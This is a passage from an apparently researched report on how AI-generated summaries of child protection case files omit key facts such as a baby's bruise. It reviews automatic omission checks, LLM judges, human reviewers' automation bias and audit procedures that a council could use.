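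In dated extraction, the model lists events with their dates and sources before writing any prose. A dated table of visits worked better than the whole record for test results, because it removed the text around them, but it did much worse on treatments. A table keeps only the information that fits its columns, so a child protection version would need a column for observations that don't fit the others.

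Earlier evidence on extracting facts is mixed. Dou and colleagues' chunk-by-chunk lists contained far more of the expected legal facts than ordinary summaries, while Asgari and colleagues found more major omissions when GPT-4 extracted facts before writing a medical note. One difference is that the legal lists were the final product, whereas GPT-4 had to turn its list back into prose. An agency could avoid losing facts at that step by giving the social worker the dated list along with the summary.

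Fixed headings expose gaps as the legal checklist does, if the model must write "nothing found" under any heading it can't fill. But models often fail to report that information is missing. Given the dated table, Wang and colleagues' models identified only 44% to 66% of the questions that the record couldn't answer. When Akinrele and colleagues asked questions based on a false premise, the models gave acceptable replies to 15% of them with the full record and 34% with extracted facts.

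A false "nothing found" could be worse than a blank, because it implies that someone or something has checked. The phrase could mean that the file contains no injuries, that the search missed the note, that the scan was unreadable, or that the model refused the passage. Software can use its logs to tell some of these cases apart and report, for example, "no injuries found in 212 documents; two scans unreadable; one passage refused". The worker would then know which three items to open.

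## Can automatic checks detect what a summary has left out?

Most automatic checks start from the summary and test what it contains, so they rarely detect omissions. Checks that start from the source, by listing its facts and looking for each one in the summary, detect more. But in a 2026 test on medical notes, the best of them flagged only 37% of the notes with a known omission. No published test appears to use child protection files, so the evidence comes from medical records, meeting transcripts, poems and computer code.

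### Overlap scores

The oldest automatic scores compare a summary with a reference, usually one that a person has written from the same source. ROUGE counts the words or phrases the two share. BERTScore uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, so "contusion" would get some credit for matching "bruise".

Neither score reflects how much a fact matters. Suppose the reference for baby Sam's file consists of the first summary shown earlier, which has 81 words and omits the bruise, plus this 17-word sentence: "On 30 March the health visitor saw a bruise on his cheek, and he cannot yet roll." The first summary contains 81 of the reference's 98 words, so its recall on the simplest version of ROUGE is 83%. A summary that keeps the bruise but drops the 25-word sentence about the last home visit contains 73 of those words, so it scores only 74%, even though its omission is less dangerous.

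Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, compared both scores with a count of omitted facts in summaries of medical consultations. For GPT-3.5, summaries with more omissions tended to score slightly lower. For GPT-4, a stronger model, they found no significant correlation. Overlap scores also need a reference summary, which an agency doesn't have for a live case because it is using the software instead of having a social worker write one.

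### How an incomplete summary passes a grounding check

A grounding check, like the one in the DBS's referral tool, tests whether the source supports each statement in a summary. In the earlier example, the software could not read the scan of the health visitor's note about Sam's bruise.

1. The tool passes the other seven entries to the model.
2. The model writes the 81-word summary.
3. The check splits the summary into statements, such as "a neighbour reported shouting in March".
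4. For each statement, the check looks for a supporting passage in the seven entries, and finds one every time.
5. The check divides the number of supported statements by the total, gets 100%, and passes the summary. Every citation opens the right page.

No step reads the health visitor's note, and a readable copy of the whole file would not change the result. A summary that gave only Sam's date of birth would also score 100%.

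*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the same limit in several widely used factuality scores, because an omitted fact leaves "no output span to verify". A check for omissions has to work in the other direction, from the source to the summary, and it has to start from every document in the file. If it starts only from the passages a search returned, or from the seven entries the software could read, it will miss the bruise too.

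### Why gaps are harder to find than additions

Even capable models can make mistakes when they are given both texts and asked what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench*, using poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They removed about a tenth of the lines from each document, gave models the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%.

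Three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code when they had to find stray lines that had been inserted. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions. Deletions were also harder to find when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omitted detail, such as a bruise, would be hard to detect.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model can attend to a line that has been inserted but not to one that has been deleted. In support of this, putting the words "missing line" at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83%. This method can't be used to check summaries, because marking the gaps requires already knowing where they are.

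These were early-2025 models, and newer ones very probably do better at a task that a simple program can solve. Checking a summary is also a different problem, because a summary leaves out almost everything in the file and the check has to decide which omissions matter.

### 500 notes with one known error each

Fox and colleagues built the most detailed test of whether an LLM judge can find omissions. They started from mock medical consultations, listed the facts in each transcript, and corrected a clinical note until it contained the important ones. They then made 500 flawed copies with one error each, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering a statement in 202. The main results use 495 of these copies.

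The researchers compared eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT model. The judges varied in three ways: whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note or also if anything important was missing, whether the answer was yes or no or a score out of ten, and whether the researchers asked once or eight times. For each judge they calculated:

**Paired score** = (pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

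A judge that guessed would score 0.5. Four of the eight show the range:

| What the prompt asked about | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Across all eight, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best judge did only a little better than guessing on omissions, even with a complete version of the note for comparison.

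In real use, the judge has no complete version for comparison and has to flag or pass a single note. The judge in the bottom row flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes-or-no judges that also checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes. An agency that adds "and check that nothing important is missing" to its prompt may simply get more warnings about all summaries, both good and bad.

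On a subset of the notes, one of these judges improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions when the model could reason at length before answering. It also improved on added content, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained. Two of the designs showed a similar pattern with a Gemini model. Fox and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

### Listing the facts first

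The judges did much better when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with many small ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and gives each remaining fact a severity grade.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
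4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The researchers also found a cheaper method by accident while using an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The optimiser produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. This prompt did poorly at first but worked once the judge had room to reason through the list.

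| | Four-step pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The last row may matter most to a social worker. They can check a statement like "The summary does not mention the bruise recorded on 30 March" in a minute, but if they are given only a score of 9 out of 10, they have to reread the file to find what is missing.

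The list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate present-or-absent answer for each fact, reached 0.79 on the same notes.

Averaging those answers loses most of the benefit. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the percentage. Sam's summary likewise scored 86% for recall despite omitting the bruise. Flagging a note whenever any critical fact was absent caught 2.7 times as many omissions as using a cut-off on the average, at the same false-alarm rate.

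#### What a pass is worth

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, which is close to the rate Fox and colleagues found in commercial scribes' notes. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag about 37 of the 150 and 23 of the other 850. Most of its warnings would be right and worth acting on. But 113 of the 940 notes it passed would still have an omission. A pass would therefore lower the chance of an omission only slightly, from 15% to 12% with the pipeline or 11% with the single prompt.

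The rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes written by the three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the flags on the other notes probably marked real omissions that the earlier, stricter checking had not accepted. After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off to suit these notes, it flagged 32% and 5%. An agency would also have to set its cut-off using its own records. Of the 45 notes with a verified omission that the pipeline flagged, it named that omission in 34.

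The whole study warrants caution. Its lead author, Sebastian Fox, is a physician who works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and he checked samples of the study's labels and results himself. The pipeline also resembles how the researchers built their test notes, which may have given it an advantage. However, a deliberately crude fact-listing judge with its own prompts was also good at separating notes with omissions from clean ones, with a paired score of 0.82, though it flagged nearly every clean note when used on its own. The researchers released their data and prompts, and reported that their company's production judge scored only 0.52 on omissions.

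The pipeline is also poor at finding false statements, because adding an invented fact to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. An agency would need to run a grounding check as well.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

In 57 of the test notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement of it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. Both methods look for the fact anywhere in the note, so they treat it as present when they find the restatement.

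Such a note is complete for someone who reads all of it, but in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Suppose the health and injuries section in a summary of Sam's file covers only his birth and missed immunisations, and the bruise appears only under "next steps", as something the worker should ask the health visitor about. A duty officer who turned straight to the injuries would conclude that Sam had not been injured. The check would pass the summary because it mentions the bruise.

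Fox and colleagues propose checking each heading separately but have not yet tested this. The method would suit summaries with fixed headings better than those written as continuous prose.

#### Changing the source instead

Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model gives the summary, instead of asking a judge whether the fact is present. For example, the software could change "bruise" to "insect bite" in the health visitor's entry. The summary's probability should then fall sharply if it mentions the bruise, but change little if it leaves the bruise out.

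**Dependence on the fact** = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original source − the same average given the changed source

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other did not. The method ranks a randomly chosen summary with the omission and a randomly chosen one without it correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The results fell to 59% to 62% after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source, so much of the signal came from matching words rather than meaning. The method also needs someone to choose the fact first, so it could not discover a missing bruise that nobody had thought to check for.

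### Deciding which missing facts matter

A source-side check is only as good as its judgement of importance. The written rubric that Fox and colleagues gave their models for grading severity asks three questions in order:

1. Would a competent clinician plausibly do something different if the error stood? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk? If so, it is also critical.
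3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting, and otherwise it is peripheral.

A clinician from outside the study applied the rubric to 12 findings, giving the same grade on nine and a grade one level away on the other three. But when the lead author graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's warnings, without seeing the pipeline's grades, he called only one critical. After looking at the context, he called six critical.

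The questions would adapt easily to child protection, with a social worker in place of the clinician. The fact list would need more thought, because the researchers' instructions allow only one fact per item. For Sam, "bruise on left cheek" and "cannot yet roll" would be separate items. Being unable to roll is normal at eight weeks, so a model grading that item alone would probably rate it as peripheral, and the pipeline would not flag a summary that left it out. The list would have to combine both facts and the mother's explanation in one item. This assessment is based on how the pipeline works, not on a test.

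MED-OMIT measures importance differently. Schumacher and colleagues have a model list the facts in a consultation, check which ones the summary omits, and propose possible diagnoses. Each omitted fact gets the higher of two penalties, one for its general importance (1, 0.5 or 0.1) and one for how unusual it is as evidence. The second penalty is 1 for a fact that is the only sign of a particular problem, and 0.25 for each of four facts that point to the same problem. Omitting Sam's bruise, the only evidence of physical harm, would therefore get the full penalty even if the model rated physical harm as unlikely. Doctors agreed with 80% of the software's decisions about what was missing and 89% of its importance ratings, though they saw those ratings before giving their own.

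Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to limit the share of omissions that a check misses. In their system, a model scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. They then use documents with known omissions to set cut-offs for both scores, so that on average the system misses no more than a chosen share of omissions, such as 15%. This limit holds only if new documents resemble those used to set the cut-offs. It is also an average, and in long documents the system still missed at least one omission 56% to 94% of the time.

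The guarantee requires reviewers to read more. The system showed them 26% to 29% of the source sentences for short radiology reports and consultation transcripts, but 62% to 72% for two sets of long hospital records and one of research articles. At the higher rates, checking a summary of an average Toronto child protection case would mean reading about 10,000 of its 15,000 words.

In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of shorter medical documents, about half of them with the system's help. They found 50.4% of the omissions without help and marked 60.3% with it, an improvement that could have been due to chance. With help, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0%, counting everything the system flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. Reviews took the same time with or without help.

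### Learning importance from past summaries

OmitEHR, the detector by Lin and colleagues, learns what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. It works in two steps, first finding the salient sentences in the record, meaning those whose content a clinician would probably have included, and then checking which of them the new summary does not cover:

**Flagged omissions** = the K most salient sentences in the record ∩ the sentences that the summary does not cover

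The symbol ∩ means that a sentence must be in both groups. K is the number of sentences the agency is willing to have checked, which was 100 in the study.

The researchers used records from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences. A language model labelled whether the content of each sentence appeared in the doctor's own summary, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels from the sentence and its place in the record. For a new summary, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record, and a language model checks only the top 100 to see whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

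For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a pipeline in which a language model judged importance directly.

| Per summary, on average | OmitEHR | Language model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions that both clinicians confirmed | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Past summaries therefore held useful information about importance that the language model's own judgement lacked. But the clinicians sometimes disagreed, and for more than four in ten of OmitEHR's candidates, neither thought the omission mattered. They also saw a language model's short explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them.

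The study measured how many warnings were right, but not what share of all omissions the detector found. Lin and colleagues point out that measuring that share would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. By design, a sentence outside the top 100 cannot produce a warning. On average, the top 100 included only about half of the sentences whose content the doctors had used, partly because a typical admission had more than 200 such sentences.

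### What a detector would learn from social workers

An agency with thousands of old case summaries could train a similar detector on them. Like a score based on expert summaries, the detector would treat whatever past social workers usually left out as unimportant. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have built such a detector.

Suppose an agency's past workers mentioned the latest home visit in 90% of their summaries, but mentioned a referral more than five years old in only 20%. A model trained on those summaries would learn to rate old referrals as low in salience. If a new summary left one out, the referral would probably rank too low for the coverage check to include it, so the detector would raise no warning. The family's worker would have a summary that had passed an apparently independent check, even though both had missed the same referral.

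OmitEHR's design could make this habit easy for its model to learn. The model uses the words of each sentence, the title of the note, the position of the note in the record and the time since the record began. In a child protection file, it could learn from those features to give less weight to old entries, as a worker with start again syndrome does. If workers had tended to dismiss reports from relatives, the model could learn to do the same from the titles of the notes.

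Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' summaries "may not capture all clinically important information", which is a version of this problem. It is probably worse in child protection, because a doctor usually learns within days or weeks whether a patient has got better, while a social worker who leaves out an old referral may never find out that it mattered. CARE has a similar weakness, because its importance labels depend on a single human-written summary of each document.

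The objection is not conclusive, because a detector learns from many workers and could still flag a fact that most of them included but one summary left out. It would probably be good at catching ordinary lapses, such as leaving out a current court order, but weak on facts that the whole agency tended to ignore.

An agency could reduce the weakness by exempting some kinds of fact from the ranking. The coverage check would then include every injury, earlier referral and removal of a sibling, however rarely past workers had mentioned them. A written list has gaps too, but social workers can read it and argue about what is missing, which they can't do with the numbers inside a trained model.

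## Do the people who rely on a summary notice what is missing?

Almost every summary tool in use depends on a person to catch its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, doctors reviewing AI drafts missed two-thirds of the planted errors, although they could see the message each draft answered. A social worker reading about an unfamiliar family has even less chance of noticing an omission unless she opens the file. The experiments in this section tested health professionals and online participants, so applying their results to social workers is an inference.

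### Checking from memory

Someone who attended a meeting can compare the note with what they remember. Fox and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 doctors used a digital scribe and assessed 356 of their notes for errors. Omissions were the most common concern, and the doctors found them in 18% of the notes. The true share may be higher, because doctors can forget what was said.

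*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists patients' worries and social circumstances among the details that scribes most often left out, so it suggests that doctors check for these first. After a home visit, a social worker could likewise start by checking the summary for anything a mother said about her partner, money or stress.

A worker who is new to the family can only look for clues in the summary that something is missing. The first summary of baby Sam's file doesn't mention a health visitor. An experienced worker might find this odd for a three-month-old and ask why, but she could just as easily assume that the visits were uneventful.

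### Doctors and faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
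- One treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI-generated drafts, yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, and five caught the diabetic emergency.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited it but left the error in. An agency can't assume that a worker who has edited a summary has checked it properly.

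Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, whereas language model judges were much worse at finding omissions than false statements. But the experiment seems to have included only two drafts of each kind, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. The omissions were also failures to act on a symptom in a short message. A doctor could spot these using medical knowledge, but finding Sam's bruise would require opening the right document.

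Other studies suggest how much the conditions matter:

| Reviewers | What could reveal the error | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors (Biro and colleagues) | The patient's message | 33% of errors |
| 3 clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | The full source document | 50% of omissions |
| 12 radiologists (cited by Fox and colleagues) | The text itself, which had words missing | 62% of omissions |

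Individual results varied widely. The radiologists' scores ranged from 42% to 92%. Without software help, the three clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. All three had co-written the paper and knew to look for missing facts, which a busy social worker might not do.

They also needed about 8.4 seconds for each sentence in the source. An average Toronto case has around 15,000 words, or perhaps 750 to 1,000 sentences, so checking a summary of it at that speed would take between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes. Reading the case notes would take about an hour.

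Even a good human check misses many omissions. If 15% of summaries lack a serious fact and reviewers catch a third of these gaps, 10% of summaries will still lack one. If reviewers never open the case file, the figure will stay close to 15%.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. A worker who never asks about injuries because the summary mentions none has made the second mistake, but most of the experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice.

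*Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it.

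Training may not stop people from relying on faulty AI output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were error-free for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

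The effort needed to make corrections also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the corrections themselves, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Adding a bruise that a case summary left out means finding the note, writing a sentence and citing the source, while approving the summary takes one click.

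These results may overstate the problem for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was strongest among online workers with no stake in the answer, and much weaker in studies where experts did realistic tasks. Social workers have a stake in whether a summary is right, but they are also busy. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks more often when their mental workload is high, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

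Experience with a tool can make a worker less likely to notice omissions, because she rarely finds out about the ones she missed. If 15% of summaries lack a serious fact, there is a 44% chance that her first five will all include the serious facts (0.85⁵). If the sixth omits a bruise and she doesn't notice, she will think she has seen six good summaries and may check the seventh less carefully.

### Does writing the history help a worker judge it?

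The British Association of Social Workers is also concerned that a worker who leaves the writing to software may think less about the family. Andrew Reece of the association, quoted by the charity CARE, said, "The time you spend writing helps you make sense of what you have heard."

Reece was responding to research on transcription tools, but the argument also applies to case histories. To write Sam's chronology, a worker has to read the health visitor's note, decide whether the bruise matters, and place it in the timeline three weeks after the police found Sam's father drunk. By then she has probably wondered whether the two events are connected. A worker who reads a finished summary does none of this, and could know every fact in it without having formed a view of the family.

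*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding from office work that fluent AI help left people feeling they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved their opinions towards the ones it suggested. A worker who edits a draft summary that dwells on a family's strengths may therefore come to see the family more favourably.

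There is also evidence against it. Professionals kept their own records before they had language models, and still judged the reports about Star Hobson one at a time. Workers with start again syndrome presumably wrote their own assessments too. Some record-keeping involves little thought, such as pasting old notes into a chronology.

A medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether chatbot-written reports had influenced doctors' own clinical notes. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing these notes from those of doctors who didn't have the reports. This is some evidence that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. However, they saw each patient themselves, while a worker reading an old file can't observe the events it describes.

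Reece's argument is plausible, but these studies don't show whether it holds for case histories. An agency could act on it with little downside by letting software collect and date the entries while the worker decides which ones matter and writes the analysis. Giving the whole task to a model may not save as much time as managers expect. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which suggested that editing AI replies could take doctors longer than writing their own.

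### When nobody has time to read the file

Without a summary, a duty officer would rarely read the whole file carefully. Published figures on how much of a file social workers read are hard to find, but reading speed sets a limit. At 250 words a minute, an officer with ten minutes could read 2,500 words, a sixth of an average Toronto case. If the file had ten important facts spread evenly through it, she would find one or two.

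Suppose instead that she has a 500-word summary with six of the ten important facts, which is close to the best models' recall on the shortest lawsuits. She could read it in two minutes and spend the other eight minutes reading original documents. She would still learn far more than she could from the file alone.

A colleague's summary would not necessarily be better than a model's. In Shemtob and colleagues' comparison, GPs rated GPT-4's summary above a fellow GP's in 25 of 70 cases.

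This is a strong argument for giving the officer the summary, but it depends on what she does next. An officer who has read a sixth of the file knows that she hasn't seen the rest and may phone the health visitor to ask about it, while one who has read a summary may think she knows the whole story. If an officer without a summary has a one in six chance of finding the bruise in the file, and learns about it by phone half the times she misses it, her overall chance of finding out is 58%. That is almost the same as the 60% chance for an officer who relies on the summary and phones nobody.

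In real use, AI can still help people on balance, even if they miss some of its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials on diagnosis. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. In a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues with 70 clinicians, AI improved their diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Experiments with planted errors can't show such a benefit, because the researchers decide how often the tool is wrong.

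#### What a fair trial would compare

A fair trial in child protection would use realistic files, each with a serious fact that senior social workers had identified in advance. The researchers would randomly give each participating worker one of three sets of material, with the same time limit that the worker would have on a normal day:

1. the summary alone;
2. the file alone;
3. the summary and the file.

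The workers would then decide what to do about the child, such as whether to ask for a medical examination, and say what else they wanted to check. Assessors would judge these decisions without knowing which material each worker had. The trial would need about 95 readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of workers who find the serious fact. The time limit is essential because workers with a whole afternoon for the file would do unrealistically well.

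Some of the summaries should include the serious fact and others should omit it, so that the trial can measure both the benefit of a complete summary and the harm of an incomplete one. An agency could then calculate how many incomplete summaries would cancel out the benefit:

**Break-even omission rate** = gain from a complete summary ÷ (gain from a complete summary + loss from an incomplete one)

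Suppose that workers make sound decisions in 70% of cases with the file alone, 80% with a complete summary and 50% with an incomplete one. A complete summary then adds 10 points and an incomplete one takes away 20, so summaries improve decisions on average if fewer than a third of them omit a serious fact. An agency might still want a much lower rate, because the children whose summaries are incomplete would be worse off than if workers had used the file alone.

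### Designs that help people check

Linking each sentence of a summary to its source helps readers check what the summary includes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone.

A list of the documents that a summary does not cite would be more useful for finding omissions. Sam's first summary cites six of his eight entries, so the list would contain only the health visitor's note and the duplicated review form. The new worker could open both within a minute and find the bruise.

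The list of uncited documents would be less useful for longer files. The Toronto cases that Moon and colleagues read averaged about 60 notes. If a summary cited 20 of them, the other 40 would contain roughly 10,000 words, or 40 minutes' reading. Sorting the notes by writer would help, because the worker could start with those from the police and health services. The list would also miss facts left out of a document that the summary does cite. Sam's second summary, which reduced the bruise to a small mark, cites the health visitor's note, so that note would not be on the list.

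Other designs show the omitted material itself. In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman argue that testing a tool in advance can reveal problems but can't show that its summary will suit a particular reader's needs. They want readers to be able to check for gaps as they work. In their example, a summary doesn't mention that someone is caring for a seriously ill relative, so a caseworker misjudges how much time and money that person has.

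The model could write a second summary of everything the first left out but, as Doshi-Velez and Glassman acknowledge, it may be confidently wrong about that material. A model that omitted a bruise from the first summary as too minor might omit it from the second as well. They think grouping the omitted passages by subject and letting the reader skim the groups may be more robust. In a child's file, this could put four missed appointments side by side, although a single bruise might end up in a group of miscellaneous health notes.

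Bedi and colleagues tested software that flags individual sentences. It drew clinicians' attention to more omissions, but an automated check of the summaries they then edited found that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not they had seen the flags. Only about 18% of the flagged sentences were true omissions by the study's standard, so the clinicians had many false alarms to dismiss. Given what Beck and colleagues found about effort, it might help if a worker could add a flagged fact to the summary, with its source, in one click.

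It may also matter whether people see the summary before or after they form their own view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The DBS, by contrast, attaches its summary as soon as a caseworker opens the case at triage. A social worker could instead read the new referral and the latest police and health reports and write down her concerns before opening the summary. The 2026 trial on diagnosis found benefits with either order, so an agency should test this approach before making it a rule.

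*Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes software that listens as a surgical team hands a patient over to intensive care and displays the items nobody has discussed yet, so that the team can supply them from memory. The researchers have tried it only in simulations. A similar display could prompt an outgoing social worker to mention injuries or older siblings while she is still in the room with her replacement.

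## How can an agency audit its summaries for dropped risk indicators?

An agency can audit its summaries by taking a sample of case files, asking experienced staff to list the facts that matter in each, and counting how many of those facts the summaries convey. There seems to be no published protocol for doing this with AI summaries of child protection files. But medical researchers, lawyers and councils already use most of the steps for other purposes, so a council could build a procedure mainly from existing methods.

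### Standards and audits that exist now

The closest things to an official safety standard are the NHS's DCB0129, which covers companies that make health software, and DCB0160, which covers organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, makers must manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while users must assess and manage the risks of deploying the software. The NHS tells organisations not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards. For digital scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks for a monitoring framework, a hazard log (a list of what could go wrong and what the organisation has done about it) and a safety case (the evidence that the product is safe enough to use).

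A bruise missing from a summary would clearly belong in a hazard log. But the current versions of the standards date from 2018. Focus groups held by NHS England in 2025 found that the standards lacked rules for AI and needed stronger ones for monitoring software after launch. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England has promised to publish example hazard logs and guidance on monitoring scribes during 2026 and 2027. DCB0160 covers social care providers, though it is unclear whether a council's child protection team counts as one.

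Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, may want to know how a council makes sure its AI-generated summaries are accurate. Its guidance, updated in October, gives the example of summaries of child protection conferences (Ofsted, 2025). Ofsted says it doesn't yet have the evidence to define good use of AI, so councils have to work out for themselves how to ensure accuracy.

Some councils already have the staff routine that an audit of summaries needs. Essex County Council's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) describe a monthly audit of 20 social care cases, each reviewed by two independent auditors. Comparing and summarising the auditors' reports takes about four working days a month. Essex tried using a language model for this task, but the audit team rated only 41.54% of its summaries as accurate and reliable. Although the team had time for only two rounds of work on the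 prompt and the council did not intend to deploy the tool, councils should be cautious about letting a model write up audit findings.

| Step | Closest existing practice | What would be new for case files |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the summary's purpose | The checklist by Khoruzhaya and colleagues for medical studies | Very little |
| 2. Sample by length, number of agencies and type of harm | Stratified sampling in surveys and legal review | The choice of groups |
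| 3. Two practitioners list the facts before seeing the summary | Essex County Council's paired auditors; experts' fact lists in tests of medical scribes | A severity rubric for harm to children |
| 4. Score each fact as kept, softened or missing | Major and minor errors in the study by Asgari and colleagues | The "softened" score |
| 5. Trace each critical loss to its cause | NHS hazard logs | Following a fact through the software |
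| 6. Repeat after every change of model or prompt | Experiments by Asgari and colleagues | Doing it routinely in a live service |

### Purpose and sample

Which facts matter depends on what the summary is for, so the council should first write down the summary's purpose, such as "a 500-word summary for a new social worker who has not met the family and will visit within five days".

A purely random sample contains too few of the files that are hardest to summarise. Suppose 70% of an agency's files are short, 20% are medium length and 10% are long. A random sample of 60 would include about six long files. The agency could instead pick 20 at random from each group, and might find that the summaries dropped a critical fact from one short file, two medium ones and six long ones. The loss rate is then 30% for long files and 8.5% overall, after weighting each group's rate by its share of the agency's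 files (0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). Dividing nine by 60 would give 15%, which overstates the overall rate because long files make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the agency's files.

The number of agencies matters because reports from outside often arrive as scans. The type of harm matters because neglect tends to appear as a pattern and physical abuse as a single entry. Dividing each of the three features into three categories would make 27 combinations, too many to cover well with 60 files, so the agency should aim for a reasonable spread on each feature separately. Someone outside the team that uses the tool should draw the sample.

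### Building the fact inventory

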